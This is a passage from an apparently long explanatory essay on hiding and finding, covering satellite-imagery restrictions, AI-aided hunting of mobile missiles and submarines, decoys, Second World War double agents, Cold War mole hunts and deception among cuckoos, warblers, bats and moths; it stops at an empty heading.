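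The US government asked satellite companies to withhold images to limit the damage. In March Planet Labs, a large American provider, began delaying images of the Middle East by 14 days. On 4 April it said it would withhold images of Iran and the surrounding region indefinitely (Shakil (2026)). According to The Jerusalem Post, the request went to all providers and was formally voluntary, and Planet expected to comply until the conflict ended. Planet would still release some images case by case, for urgent needs or in the public interest (New Space Economy (2026)).

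These limits probably hid more from the public than from Iran. TheWrap's *Satellite Company Halts Distribution of Images That Help Press Cover Iran War* reported that news organizations lost one of their few ways to check claims about strikes. Iran kept publishing satellite evidence of the damage it had done to American bases (Small Wars Journal). Planet had already told the Inquirer that MizarVision's wartime images did not come from Planet's satellites. One specialist thought that MizarVision bought many of them from a Chinese operator, which Washington could not ask to stop.

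### Hunting mobile missiles

Concealment matters much more for nuclear weapons. A nuclear state deters attack if enough of its weapons would survive a first strike to retaliate. It can help ensure that enough survive by hardening their shelters, hiding them, or building many of them.

Keir Lieber and Daryl Press argue in the Belfer Center's *Nuclear Deterrence in the Computer Age* (2017) that hardened silos, large arsenals and concealment all protect nuclear forces less than they used to. In 1985 a warhead from an American submarine had about a 9% chance of destroying a hardened silo, and by 2017 it had about a 90% chance. Arsenals had also shrunk since the Cold War. Lieber and Press think hiding is getting harder too. In the 1991 Gulf War the American-led coalition had enormous difficulty finding Iraq's mobile missiles, but the United States can now search with drones, better radar satellites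 and sensors on the ground.

Press (2023), in *Deterrence and Arms Control in an Era of Rapid Technological Change*, adds that continuous observation reveals how an enemy's forces usually behave, which makes them easier to follow in a crisis. AI can then look for faint patterns in the noisy data, which is what it does best. Sam Winter-Levy and Nikita Lalwani, who doubt that AI will end nuclear deterrence, told 80,000 Hours, a career advice organization, that AI is well suited to finding mobile launchers. China parades its launchers through Beijing, so there are plenty of pictures to train on.

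The attacker can bombard the whole area where a launcher might be, so it doesn't need an exact position. That area grows quickly as information ages. A launcher that drives at 40 kilometers an hour for half an hour after its last sighting could be anywhere within 20 kilometers, an area of about 1,260 square kilometers if roads run in every direction. After three minutes, the area is only about 13 square kilometers. If one warhead could destroy every launcher within 50 square kilometers, the attacker would need about 25 warheads in the first case and one in the second. The area grows with the square of both the time since the sighting and the launcher's speed, so doubling the speed quadruples the area.

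A disarming strike also has to destroy nearly everything. If an attacker has a 99% chance of destroying each of 100 launchers, and the chances are independent, it has only a 37% chance of destroying them all.

### Listening for submarines

Seawater blocks light and radar, so navies find submerged submarines mostly by sound. *Undersea nuclear forces* (Stefanick, 2025) notes that nuclear submarines have become so quiet that they sometimes collide underwater. If sound spreads evenly in all directions, the area one microphone can cover is proportional to the power of the submarine's noise. If a submarine emits a tenth as much noise, a searcher therefore needs ten times as many microphones, or software that can detect a signal a tenth as strong.

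AI can help with that software. Sanchez (2026), in *Seeing Through "Transparent Oceans"*, examined technologies expected to expose submarines and found that only AI applied to passive sonar, which listens without sending out sound, would improve detection. He expects gradual gains and considers a threat to missile submarines highly unlikely in the coming decades.

Others are less confident. An article from City St George's, a university in London, argues that AI, sensor networks and underwater drones are making it harder for submarines to stay hidden, which is their main protection. Chen's *AI could cut a submarine’s survival chance to 5%* reports an even bleaker forecast from a Chinese defense industry study. But the 5% is a submarine's chance of escaping an attack, and the hunter must first find it in tens of millions of square kilometers of ocean.

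Stefanick adds that better sensors may protect submarines more than they threaten them. China and Russia keep their missile submarines near home, where they can install sensors and mines to catch American forces hunting them. Installing and maintaining the same equipment off a distant enemy's coast is much harder. But Lieber and Press point out that during the Cold War, the United States at times trailed every Soviet missile submarine at sea.

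### Fog of war machines

Edward Geist, a researcher at RAND, thinks that AI could help hiders more than finders. He and Marjory Blumenthal wrote the 2019 RAND commentary that disputed Admiral Owens's vision of an all-seeing commander, and he developed the argument in a 2023 book, *Deterrence Under Uncertainty*. He argues that militaries could build "fog of war machines," software that plans deception as systematically as other software plans attacks. In a review of the book, also titled *Deterrence under Uncertainty*, Karadeniz (2025) describes these machines as systems that combine tools such as fake images, false signals and radar deception.

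The hider starts with better data because it can observe its own forces closely, simulate an enemy's search and test countermeasures, while the finder has to learn from whatever it manages to collect. Geist and Blumenthal also note that software for spotting fakes needs genuine examples for comparison. A hider can keep those scarce, or add the marks of a fake to its genuine radio traffic.

Geist's other argument comes from computer science. Suppose three sensors each report ten vehicles, and an analyst has to decide which reports describe the same vehicle. There are about 10<sup>13</sup> ways to match them. With ten decoys added, there are about 6 × 10<sup>36</sup>. Reports from two sensors can be matched quickly, but with three or more the general problem is NP-hard, and no known method solves every case quickly. More data can rule out false pictures of the battlefield, but it also increases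 the computation needed to find the true one.

This argument proves less than it seems to. Lin (2025) points out in *More Data Is Not the Answer*, an admiring review, that such results describe the worst case. Typical battlefields may be easier, and a nearly optimal answer may be good enough. An army also has to keep to roads and deliver fuel, so unlike a good cipher, it leaves patterns that a learning system can use.

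A shortage of evidence limits AI-aided analysis more than a shortage of computing power does. If a decoy and a real launcher give the same readings on every sensor, no amount of reasoning can tell them apart.

RAND's 2026 report on four military competitions, by Heitzenrater, Frelinger and colleagues, concludes that AI favors hiders. According to ScienceBlog's *The Next War Will Be Won by Whoever Has the Most Expendable Robots*, the report argues that the fog of war will persist and may thicken. AI could direct swarms of decoys, produce fake radio traffic, show the enemy selected real forces, and time movements for when no satellite is overhead. India timed its movements this way without AI in 1998, but there are many more satellites now. In a passage quoted by the MIT Security Studies Program, the report recommends that the US military use AI to exploit "mass, deception, mission command,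 and cyber resilience." Geist is one of the report's seven authors, so it isn't independent support for his view. Its analysis is also mainly theoretical.

Press replies that early AI systems were easy to fool but will improve as they train on more data. Whether they do depends largely on the data. A finder that has watched real launchers for years, using sensors the hider doesn't know about, could learn differences that the hider never thought to remove. But if the hider controls most of what the finder sees, more training may only teach the finder what the hider wants it to believe.

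### What a decoy has to imitate

Ryan and Singer (2025), in *The Future of Deception in War*, distinguish between deception that leaves an enemy unsure and deception that convinces it of something false. Scattering decoys mostly creates uncertainty, but something as simple as a recording can create a false belief. Before an attack near the Ukrainian village of Lyptsi in December 2024, drones dropped loudspeakers behind Russian lines that played Ukrainian voices. Ukrainian ground robots then attacked elsewhere and took part of a Russian trench.

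How much a decoy costs depends on how the enemy looks at it.

| Observer's sensor | What it picks up from a real launcher | What a decoy needs |
|---|---|---|
| Camera | Shape, shadow and tire tracks | A painted model and some tracks |
| Infrared camera | Heat from the engine | A heater |
| Radar | Echoes from metal, and movement | Reflectors, and something to move it |
| Radio receiver | The crew's transmissions | A transmitter with believable traffic |
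| Continuous video | Crews, fuel trucks and routines | People and vehicles that come and go |

A decoy that meets every criterion in the table may cost nearly as much as a real launcher. The hider can sometimes save money by instead making the real launcher look more like a cheap decoy.

In Ukraine, decoys have cost far less than the missiles wasted on them. Ukrainian officials told the Washington Post in 2022 that wooden copies of American rocket launchers had drawn at least ten Russian cruise missiles within a few weeks. Officials may exaggerate such successes, but even a few would have been worthwhile, since a Ukrainian steel company has made decoy weapons for under $1,000 each and a cruise missile costs something like a million dollars. Russia also uses decoys against air defenses, and by late 2024 unarmed decoys made up roughly half the drones it sent into Ukraine.

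The ratio is less favorable when the enemy can check targets cheaply. A small drone that costs about $500 can fly up to a suspicious gun, look at it from several sides and attack only if it seems real. But checking takes time and a pilot's attention, and enough decoys can use up both.

How much decoys help also depends on how many mistakes the observer can tolerate. If 20 launchers are hidden among 180 decoys, a detector that flags 90% of launchers and 10% of decoys will flag 18 of each. An army that hits all 36 wastes half its shots but destroys most of the launchers, which is a good result. But if a country is attempting a disarming nuclear strike, the two launchers it missed can still retaliate.

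MacDonald calculated in *Hide and Seek* (2021) that tracking mobile nuclear missiles by radar from space would take 50 or more satellites and a few hundred billion dollars, and that cheap or already available countermeasures could defeat the system. The price may have fallen, because the US National Reconnaissance Office has launched more than 200 satellites since 2023. Lalwani mentioned two such countermeasures to 80,000 Hours, decoys and netting over roads, and neither has become much more expensive.

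### Fooling the software

A program trained on ordinary bombers may fail to recognize one with something odd on its wings, even when a human analyst can. In 2023 Russia began laying car tires on the wings of parked bombers. An American military technology official later said the tires made it hard for image-matching software to identify the bombers as aircraft, although some observers had first thought the tires were protection against drones.

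In an earlier American test, engineers spent six days training a system to detect approaching Marines. On the seventh day, eight Marines tried to reach it undetected, and all succeeded. Two somersaulted, two hid under a cardboard box, and one dressed as a fir tree. The system had learned to recognize people walking. Newer models are trained on far broader data and would presumably be harder to fool this way. Even so, an essay from West Point's Modern War Institute recommends presenting an enemy's AI with unfamiliar inputs or flooding it with false signals, partly to make commanders stop trusting it.

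*To China's War Planners, AI is Just Another Thing to Deceive* (Singer and Graham, 2025) describes how Chinese troops train for what their planners call "counter-AI warfare." They learn to change how their vehicles appear to cameras, radar and heat sensors, to slip false data into an enemy's systems, and to swamp its computers with noise. They also practice noticing when their own AI is wrong, so they evidently expect their enemies to try the same things.

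### What physics won't let a hider remove

A diesel engine turns more than half of its fuel's energy into waste heat, which paint and software can't get rid of. A net can spread the heat out, and a tunnel can hold it for a while. Motion also exposes a vehicle, because it shifts the frequency of the radar echo and makes the vehicle stand out from the ground. A launcher can avoid both signs by stopping and turning off its engine, but it then stays where somebody may have seen it park.

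Hiding therefore makes it harder to fight. Troops who never move, transmit or start an engine are hard to find but can't do much, and an airfield can't be hidden. In the Iran war, American commanders reportedly dispersed their personnel because several bases had become too dangerous to run normally. Asked about rivals passing intelligence to Iran, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth said that "ultimately we move things around."

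Small or brief operations can still surprise an enemy that is watching closely. In August 2024 Ukraine assembled thousands of troops and invaded Russia's Kursk region, although drones and satellites were monitoring the front. In June 2025 it attacked Russian bombers with drones smuggled deep into Russia inside trucks. Anyone could find the bombers in commercial satellite images. The trucks were also in plain view but looked like ordinary trucks.

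### If one side gets far ahead

Most of the case for hiders assumes that they have time to respond. AI Frontiers' *An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence* considers a scenario in which one country's AI is well ahead of its rivals', and notes that mobile launchers are easy to destroy once an attacker has their accurate, current positions. According to Perry World House's *Exploring the Implications of Military Artificial Intelligence for Deterrence*, Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang have argued that the prospect of a rival developing superintelligent AI could create opportunities for a disarming preventive strike.

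Winter-Levy accepts that such windows could open but thinks few leaders would dare to use them. An attacker can't rehearse a strike on every submarine at once, so it would have to trust a system that nobody had tested under real conditions. Lalwani asks whether a president would believe it if told that an AI had located all of China's nuclear weapons with complete certainty. A president who expected to be attacked anyway might need less convincing.

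Hiders also respond only to threats they know about. The Soviet navy learned how well the Americans were tracking its submarines partly from John Walker, an American naval officer who sold secrets to Moscow from the late 1960s until his arrest in 1985. The navy then built quieter submarines.

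## How well do spies hide, and how well are they found?

Counterintelligence is the work of finding an adversary's spies. The FBI learned that John Walker was selling naval secrets only when his former wife called to report him. Counterintelligence officers also try to use the spies they find to pass on false reports, because an enemy may believe a report from an agent it trusts that it would doubt from anyone else.

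### How Britain ran Germany's spies

During the Second World War, many German spies who fell into British hands agreed to work for Britain, since the alternative was often execution. According to MI5, Britain's domestic security service, 120 German agents became British double agents. From January 1941 a group called the Twenty Committee coordinated the false information they sent. (In Roman numerals twenty is XX, a double cross.)

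Masterman (1972), the Oxford historian who chaired the committee, lists seven aims for the work in *The Double-Cross System in the War of 1939 to 1945*, the last of which was deceiving the Germans about Allied plans. The others include catching new spies as they arrived and working out German intentions from the questions the Germans asked their agents. Arresting a spy usually prompted the Germans to send another, so keeping the old one at work was often more useful.

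Masterman's boldest claim is that "we actively ran and controlled the German espionage system in this country." The British learned about new spies from intercepted radio messages, and the Allies found nothing in German files after the war that made him doubt this. But at least one spy, a Dutchman named Engelbertus Fukken, escaped notice for about five months. He parachuted into England in 1940 and lived in Cambridge until he ran out of money and shot himself.

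Near-complete control made the lies much more believable. Five independent reports of the same story would have been strong evidence for it. If one office in London wrote all five, they deserved no more weight than a single report, but the Germans didn't know the reports shared a source.

Juan Pujol, a Spaniard whom the British codenamed GARBO, was the best of the double agents. According to MI5's *Agent GARBO*, British officials turned him away three times, so he got German intelligence to hire him and, from Lisbon, sent it invented reports about England. He had never been to Britain, and the Germans didn't notice his mistake when he wrote that men in Glasgow would do anything for a litre of wine.

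Pujol (codenamed GARBO) reached London in 1942. He and his MI5 case officer, Tomás Harris, eventually invented 27 sub-agents and wrote 315 letters to the Germans, averaging 2,000 words each. They also sent true information when it could do no harm. Before the Allied landings in North Africa, Pujol reported a convoy painted in Mediterranean camouflage, in a letter timed to arrive too late to be useful. His German controllers apologized for the delay and called his reports magnificent.

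### Fortitude

Operation Fortitude used this trust to protect the Normandy landings of June 1944. The double agents reported that a large American army group under General George Patton was waiting in southeast England to attack the Pas de Calais, the part of France nearest to Britain. The group's divisions didn't exist. Hitler already thought Calais was the most likely target, so the British only had to strengthen that belief.

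They also gave him a reason to keep believing it after the landings. On 9 June GARBO reported that Patton's forces had not moved and that Normandy was a diversion. Thames & Hudson's *GARBO* notes that the German command had authorized sending a powerful armored division to Normandy the day before, but it then canceled the move. MI5 says the Germans kept 21 divisions around Calais through July and August.

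Decrypts again let the Allies check what the Germans believed. The BBC's *The piece of paper that fooled Hitler* describes a message, decoded at Bletchley Park after the landings had begun, that showed German intelligence had accepted the Calais story. With such feedback, the British could drop a story that wasn't working or add detail to one that was.

MI5 benefits from Fortitude's reputation, and the historian Mary Kathryn Barbier argued in *D-Day Deception* (2007) that Fortitude's importance has been exaggerated. The Germans already expected a landing near Calais, which helped the deception but makes its effect hard to measure, since they might have kept many of those divisions there anyway.

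MI5, which ran these agents, was much worse at finding spies in its own offices. Anthony Blunt worked there from 1940 to 1945 and told Moscow about Double-Cross while it was going on. He confessed in 1964, after an American he had recruited as a student informed on him.

### Whaley's count of surprises

We can't judge how often deception works from one famous success. In *Stratagem*, Whaley (1969) searched 16 wars between 1914 and 1968 for every case of strategic surprise or deception at the start of a war, campaign or major battle, and found 68.

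| | Victim surprised | Victim not surprised |
|---|---|---|
| Attacker used deception | 50 | 7 |
| Attacker used no deception | 11 | Not counted |

Deceivers achieved surprise in 50 of 57 cases, or 88%. Whaley concluded that the deceiver almost always succeeds, however skilled the victim is at deception. Even the British, he notes, kept fearing a German invasion for more than a year after Hitler had canceled it, because of a rather flimsy hoax.

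The empty cell in the table means we have no success rate for attackers who didn't use deception. Whaley collected 53 operations with neither surprise nor deception, but only as examples. He also had the impression that most attacks since 1914 had a single, obvious objective. Deception therefore probably improves the odds of surprise, though his data can't show by how much.

His search method also made him more likely to find successful deceptions than failed ones. About halfway through the research, he made it a rule to look closely for even faint hints of deception whenever a source reported surprise. He had no similar prompt to look for failed deceptions, and a false plan that the enemy ignored may not appear in any history book. If he missed 50 such failures, the success rate would be 47% instead of 88%.

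In Whaley's data, attackers who achieved surprise inflicted an average of 14.5 casualties for each one they suffered, compared with 1.7 for attackers who didn't. A few lopsided battles account for much of the higher average. When he dropped the most extreme tenth of the cases, the averages fell to 5.3 and 1.1, so surprise still looks very valuable.

He also found that false alarms preceded 17 of 102 surprise attacks, compared with 3 of 61 attacks that surprised nobody. In at least five of the 17, some of the warnings were correct when the spies sent them, but the attacker then postponed. Several excellent sources lost credibility this way just before they gave the right date.

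### When any evidence might be a plant

The Germans trusted their agents too much. James Angleton, who ran counterintelligence at the CIA from 1954 to 1974, made the opposite mistake. He had worked in London during the war and knew what double agents could do. He had also been friends with Kim Philby, a senior British intelligence officer who turned out to be working for Moscow.

In December 1961 a KGB officer named Anatoliy Golitsyn defected. He told the CIA that it had a Soviet mole (a spy inside the service), and that the KGB would send false defectors to discredit him. Yuri Nosenko, another KGB officer, contacted the Americans six months later and defected in early 1964. He said that the KGB had never recruited Lee Harvey Oswald, who had killed President Kennedy in November 1963. Angleton thought Nosenko was one of the false defectors.

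Officers in the CIA's Soviet division shared this suspicion and locked Nosenko up for more than three years, much of it in a windowless concrete cell. He had lied about his rank and about a telegram recalling him to Moscow, which made him look like a plant. But he had also helped the Americans find microphones in their Moscow embassy. His accusers answered that the KGB would let a false defector reveal some real secrets, as the British had with GARBO's convoy. Once they accepted this, they no longer treated his correct information as evidence that he was genuine, though they still held his mistakes against him.

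This reasoning has a limit, because no service will give away secrets worth more than the deception it is protecting. A defector who exposes several valuable spies is therefore probably genuine. Nosenko's accusers thought the KGB had already written off the secrets he revealed, but they had no equivalent of the German decrypts from which to learn what the KGB valued, so they couldn't settle the matter.

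The CIA decided in 1968 that Nosenko was genuine and later employed him as a consultant. Tennent Bagley, who had handled his case, still argued in *Spy Wars* (2007) that Nosenko was a plant.

Meanwhile the agency investigated dozens of its own officers and found no mole among them. Peter Karlow lost his career partly because his family's original name, Klibanski, fitted Golitsyn's description. Congress later passed a law that let the CIA compensate him. Moles are so rare that even careful hunts mostly catch innocent people. If investigators are looking for one mole among 5,000 officers and wrongly flag only 1% of them, about 50 innocent people will come under suspicion.

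### What exposed Ames and Hanssen

Two real moles later did enormous damage. Aldrich Ames, a CIA officer, began selling secrets to the KGB in April 1985, and the FBI arrested him in February 1994. Robert Hanssen, an FBI agent, spied for Moscow, with long breaks, from 1979 until his arrest in February 2001.

The Soviets nearly gave Ames away early on by arresting so many of the CIA's agents in 1985 and 1986 that the agency knew something had gone badly wrong. The KGB then spread false explanations, including a story that it was reading the CIA's communications. Edward Lee Howard, a former CIA trainee who had fled to Moscow, seemed to account for some of the losses.

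Ames was not especially careful. He paid cash for a $540,000 house on a government salary, and a colleague reported his new wealth in 1989. But he passed two polygraph tests while spying. In 1992 a CIA officer, Sandra Grimes, compared the dates of his bank deposits with those of his approved lunches with a Soviet diplomat. He had met the diplomat on 17 May 1985 and deposited $9,000 the next day, and other deposits also followed lunches. Some accounts say that a Russian source also helped to identify him.

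In the Hanssen case, inference led the FBI to spend years pursuing the wrong man, an innocent CIA officer named Brian Kelley. To test him, the FBI had a man pose as a Russian agent and offer to help him escape. Kelley reported the approach, and investigators took this as a sign of how clever he was. In 2000 the FBI paid a former KGB officer about $7 million for material from the file on its unknown spy. Even the KGB hadn't known Hanssen's name, but the file included a bag with his fingerprints on it and a tape. Investigators expected to hear Kelley on the tape, but the voice was Hanssen's.

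A 2003 review by the Justice Department's inspector general blamed Hanssen's long career on the FBI's weak internal security more than on his skill. More intelligent investigators might have caught Ames several years sooner, because the useful facts were already in bank and personnel records. Reasoning alone seems less likely to have exposed Hanssen. Informants or stolen records played a part in exposing most of the spies described here, and a spy has little control over records that other people keep.

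### False names and real data

Ubiquitous technical surveillance now endangers spies who travel under false names. The term, used by the Justice Department's Office of the Inspector General (DOJ OIG, 2025), means the widespread collection and analysis of data to connect people to things, events or locations. The data come from cameras, phones, payments, travel records and online activity.

Combining coincidences is powerful because few people share several of them. If one person in 100 could have made each of four purchases, and the purchases are independent, only one in 100 million could have made all four. Real purchases aren't independent, but researchers at MIT found in 2015 that four card transactions were enough to identify 90% of cardholders in supposedly anonymous data.

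DOJ OIG's *Audit of the Federal Bureau of Investigation's Efforts to Mitigate the Effects* (2025) describes how a Mexican drug cartel used such methods in 2018. A hacker working for the cartel watched people enter the American embassy in Mexico City and picked out an FBI official. He obtained call records and location data from the official's phone, then used the city's cameras to follow the official and see whom he met. According to the FBI agent on the case, the cartel used this information to intimidate potential informants and killed some of them.

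Some officials at the FBI and CIA called the threat "existential," but the FBI's response was weak. In 2023 it asked a group of senior officials to list its vulnerabilities. The list DOJ OIG received was one page long and consisted mostly of questions, such as whether existing policies were sufficient. The FBI's counterintelligence division had already studied how surveillance could expose a typical investigation, but the office leading the group didn't know about the study until the auditors mentioned it. DOJ OIG's *Audit of the U.S. Department of Justice's Efforts to Mitigate the Effects* is still under way and extends the inquiry to the whole department.

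Phone records and camera footage are most useful when investigators know where to start. After CIA officers kidnapped a cleric in Milan in 2003, Italian police reconstructed the operation from mobile phone records. In 2010, police in Dubai used hotel and airport cameras to trace the team that had killed a Hamas official. Both forces knew where and roughly when the crime had happened, so they could work backward. Finding an unknown spy in a crowd before anything has happened is much harder.

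AI may narrow that gap. Aaron Brown, then a CIA case officer, warned colleagues in 2018 that software would soon recognize people by their walk, but many were skeptical. David Ignatius reported in the *Washington Post* in 2025 that a research system combining face, body and gait could verify people from up to a kilometer away with 83% accuracy. Searching a large crowd would still produce many false matches, though phone and travel records could eliminate most of them. Brown now runs an AI company, so he has a commercial interest in the subject.

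Other practitioners expect spying to change rather than end. Anne Neuberger, then a White House national security official, argued in *Foreign Affairs* in January 2025 that AI would help American agencies search images and intercepted messages much faster. In December 2025, Blaise Metreweli, the head of Britain's foreign intelligence service, MI6, said her officers must be as comfortable with computer code as with human sources.

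Hiders can use AI too, such as to write a convincing online history for someone who doesn't exist. But a false identity also needs years of entries in databases that other people control, and a border guard may already have an intelligence officer's fingerprints under another name. An agency can avoid these problems by having officers use their real names or by recruiting sources online. Cameras are also less of a threat to spies like Ames and Hanssen, who worked under their real names.

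### The spies nobody found

Any list of famous spies leaves out the ones who were never caught, so the average time it took to catch the others is a poor guide to how long spies usually go undetected. Such a list can also make spies seem harder to catch than they are, because a service that catches a spy and secretly turns him has good reason not to announce it.

A better test is to count the spies in the other side's files whom counterintelligence had missed. Vasili Mitrokhin, a KGB archivist, brought notes on thousands of files to Britain in 1992. His notes included Melita Norwood, a secretary who had spied for about 35 years and passed on British atomic secrets. MI5 had suspected her in the 1960s but found no evidence it could use. She was 87 when newspapers named her, and Britain never prosecuted her.

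Using Soviet messages that American analysts decrypted in the Venona project, the historians John Earl Haynes and Harvey Klehr counted 349 people in the United States who had secret dealings with Soviet intelligence, mostly in the 1940s. Investigators matched 171 of them to real names, while the other 178 appear only under cover names. The count is rough because the analysts read only a small part of the Soviet traffic.

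## Who wins when animals deceive each other?

Biologists can measure deception among animals by experiment, for example by putting a false egg in a nest and seeing whether the owner throws it out. Deception among spies is harder to measure, because nobody knows how many were never caught. The animals need not intend to deceive anyone. If cuckoos whose eggs look like their hosts' eggs have more surviving young, such eggs become more common. Hosts that can tell the difference then do better, which favors cuckoos that lay even closer copies. Biologists call this coevolution, because each species evolves in response to the other.

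### Unequal stakes

The biologists Dawkins and Krebs argued in *Arms races between and within species* (1979) that the side under stronger natural selection may get ahead. A rabbit that loses a chase dies, while a fox that loses one only misses a meal, so selection should improve the prey's defenses more than the predator's attacks. Dawkins and Krebs called this the life-dinner principle.

Dawkins later described the rare-enemy effect, which can work the other way. If an enemy is rare, defenses against it bring little benefit. Every cuckoo descends from an unbroken line of cuckoos that fooled a host, but many hosts never meet a cuckoo.

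McLean, Herberstein and Kokko (2024), in *Asymmetric arms races between predators and prey*, put both effects into one model. Selection is stronger on prey than on predators only if

*b* < (*ap*)² × (*N*<sub>pred</sub>/*N*<sub>prey</sub>) × (*μ*<sub>pred</sub>/*μ*<sub>prey</sub>).

Here *b* measures how easily a predator starves after failed hunts, *a* is how often each predator attacks, and *p* is the share of attacks that succeed. *N* is the size of each population and *μ* is its death rate from other causes. With 100 prey for every predator, the right-hand side is 100 times smaller than with equal numbers, so the life-dinner principle is much less likely to hold.

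In a second model, both species evolve running speed, and the faster animal wins each chase. Suppose speeds within each species have a standard deviation of 1 unit, and predators are on average 1 unit faster than prey. Predators then win 76% of chases, and they still win 76% if both species become 10 units faster.

McLean and colleagues find that in many of these races, both sides end up improving at the same pace and the success rate stays constant. If predators fall far behind, the few that still catch prey have a large advantage, so the species catches up. Prey that fall behind don't always catch up, because when predators are rare enough, nearly every attack can succeed without putting much pressure on prey to improve. The model leaves out the drawbacks of being fast, which would eventually stop both species from getting faster, but its logic also applies to traits such as camouflage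 and eyesight.

### When it pays to accept a cuckoo's egg

A female common cuckoo takes one egg from a small bird's nest and lays her own in its place, all in under ten seconds. Her chick hatches first and pushes the other eggs out. The hosts then feed it for about five weeks.

*Cuckoos and cowbirds versus hosts* (Davies, 1999) describes experiments in which Davies and Michael Brooke put model eggs in reed warblers' nests. The warblers were more likely to reject an egg if it looked unlike their own, if it appeared at dawn, or if they had seen a stuffed cuckoo on the nest. Real cuckoos lay eggs that resemble the warblers', and they lay them quickly and in the afternoon, all of which makes rejection less likely.

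Even so, the warblers accepted 97% of the well-matched model eggs and 81% of real cuckoo eggs. Davies explains this by calculating how many of its own eggs a warbler can expect to keep.

| Warbler's policy | Cuckoo egg in the nest | No cuckoo egg |
|---|---|---|
| Accept every egg | 0 | 4 |
| Reject the oddest egg | 1.75 | 3.64 |

When the cuckoo's egg is a good copy, a warbler that tries to reject it picks the wrong egg 30% of the time and loses the whole brood. The other 70% of the time, it removes the right egg but breaks an average of half an egg of its own, leaving 2.5 of its eggs. If there is no cuckoo egg, the warbler still makes a mistake 30% of the time and loses 1.2 eggs each time.

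Warblers therefore benefit from rejecting eggs only if more than about 17% of nests contain a cuckoo egg. (Davies rounds 3.64 to 3.6 and gets 19%.) The share was 22% at his study site in 1985, 9% the next year, and 6% across Britain. Warblers usually do better to accept the eggs, for the same reason that a sensible B in the bargaining example ignores a detector's flags when few rivals bluff.

The warblers also adjust to the risk. After seeing a stuffed cuckoo on the nest, they rejected 56% of well-matched eggs. At Wicken Fen in eastern England, cuckoos declined over a decade until only 2% to 6% of nests had a cuckoo egg in the mid-1990s. During that decline, the warblers' rejection of badly matched eggs fell from 75% to 25%. That is too fast for genetic change, so individual birds were probably responding to how many cuckoos were around. The drop in rejection gave each remaining cuckoo a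 better chance of having its egg accepted.

### Eggs as signatures

Hosts can also make their eggs harder to copy. The eggs of the tawny-flanked prinia, a small African warbler, range from white to blue, red and olive, with many kinds of markings. Each female lays the same type all her life, so her eggs work like a signature. The cuckoo finch, which lays in prinia nests, produces a similar range of eggs. But a cuckoo finch doesn't choose nests by egg color, so she succeeds only if her egg happens to match.

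In *How to evade a coevolving brood parasite*, Spottiswoode and Stevens (2011) moved eggs between prinia nests in Zambia, and the prinias rejected 63 of 125. From these results they estimated that prinias would reject 49% of real cuckoo finch eggs. Another host, the red-faced cisticola, lays much less varied eggs but notices smaller differences. Its estimated rejection rate was 52%, so the two defenses worked about equally well.

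Prinias overlook some reliable clues that an egg isn't their own. Their eggs have fine scribbles that cuckoo finch eggs lack, but *Combined measures of mimetic fidelity explain imperfect mimicry* (2023) reports that painting scribbles on cuckoo finch eggs made no difference to how prinias treated them. Cuckoo finches therefore don't need to copy the scribbles.

Prinias are also much worse at rejecting eggs that closely match their own. In *Visual complexity of egg patterns predicts egg rejection according to Weber's law* (Dixit, Apostol and colleagues, 2022), they rejected 19 of 119 eggs, all of which looked like a good match to a human. Cuckoo finches also improve their chances by laying in the same nest more than once. Experiments show that prinias become less likely to reject foreign eggs as these make up more of the clutch.

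The eggs of both species have changed quickly. *Host-Parasite Arms Races and Rapid Changes in Bird Egg Appearance* (Spottiswoode and Stevens, 2012) compared eggs from 2007–2009 with eggs that a collector had gathered in the same area, mostly in the 1970s and 1980s. The range of colors had nearly quadrupled in both species, after adjusting for the number of eggs in each sample. Cuckoo finch eggs matched the colors of prinia eggs from their own period better than those from the other period. Prinias today would therefore probably reject more cuckoo finch eggs if those eggs still looked as they did in the 1970s.

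The two species' egg colors matched more closely in the older sample, which suggests that prinia eggs are diversifying faster than cuckoo finch eggs. The cuckoo finches' copies of the markings improved in some features and got worse in others. Nobody ran rejection experiments there in the 1970s, so we don't know whether the share of successful deceptions has changed.

Signatures can defeat even an almost perfect copy. African cuckoos lay in the nests of fork-tailed drongos, and the two species' eggs are so similar that a statistical test using color and pattern identified only about two-thirds correctly. But a drongo that knows its own eggs doesn't need to know what cuckoo eggs look like. Lund, Dixit and colleagues (2023), in *When perfection isn't enough*, estimate that drongos reject 93.7% of cuckoo eggs, but would reject only 35.9% if every drongo laid the average drongo egg and every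 cuckoo the average cuckoo egg.

These estimates come from a simulation with only 28 cuckoo eggs. They imply that a female African cuckoo produces about one surviving chick every four years, which seems very low for a fairly common bird. Lund and colleagues suggest that the cuckoos may live long enough to make up for it, or that more cuckoos keep arriving from places where drongos are easier to fool.

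A stricter host normally catches more foreign eggs but also throws out more of its own. Dixit, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Categorical identity signatures can reduce host error rates during brood parasitism*, found that zitting cisticolas, whose eggs come in six distinct types with almost nothing in between, do well on both counts. They rejected 51 of 52 foreign eggs of a different type from their own and accepted 35 of 38 of the same type. Of the four host species in the study, they made the fewest errors of both kinds. An odd-looking egg of the right type is probably the bird's own, so the bird can safely keep it. If the six types were equally common, a parasite that laid at random would match the host's type in only one nest in six.

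### Bats and moths

Most insect-eating bats hunt by echolocation, calling and listening for the echoes. Many moths have evolved ears that can hear these calls. According to *The anti-bat strategy of ultrasound absorption*, evasive flight raises these moths' chance of survival by 40% to 50% compared with earless species in the same area. Ears also have drawbacks, and some moths that no longer face bats have partly lost their hearing.

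A bat can counter a moth's hearing by calling more quietly. The moth hears the call directly, but the bat relies on a much weaker echo. If sound spreads evenly and the air absorbs none of it, the distance at which the moth hears the bat varies with the square root of the call's power, while the distance at which the bat detects the moth varies with the fourth root. Suppose a moth can hear a loud bat from 30 meters away, and the bat can detect the moth from 10. If the bat calls with a hundredth of the power, the moth hears it from 3 meters and the bat detects the moth from about 3.2. The bat can now detect the moth from slightly farther away than the moth can hear it, but it searches much less air.

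The barbastelle, a European bat that eats mainly eared moths, seems to hunt this way. Holger Goerlitz and colleagues reported in 2010 that its calls were 10 to 100 times lower in amplitude than those of other bats that catch insects in flight. Some moths, however, are very sensitive to faint calls. Most eared moths turn away from faint calls and loop or dive only when calls are loud, but *Early erratic flight response of the lucerne moth* describes a species that starts flying erratically while the bat is still distant.

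Some tiger moths make rapid clicks that jam bats' sonar. A bat judges distance by the delay between its call and the echo. *A framework for understanding post-detection deception in predator–prey interactions* (2023) explains that clicks arriving close to the echo can spoil this measurement and make the bat strike in the wrong place. The clicks hide the moth's exact position but not its presence. Bats can partly overcome the jamming. *High duty cycle moth sounds jam bat echolocation* (2022) reports that they compensate by changing the length of their "buzz," the burst of fast calls just before a capture.

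### Harmless prey that look dangerous

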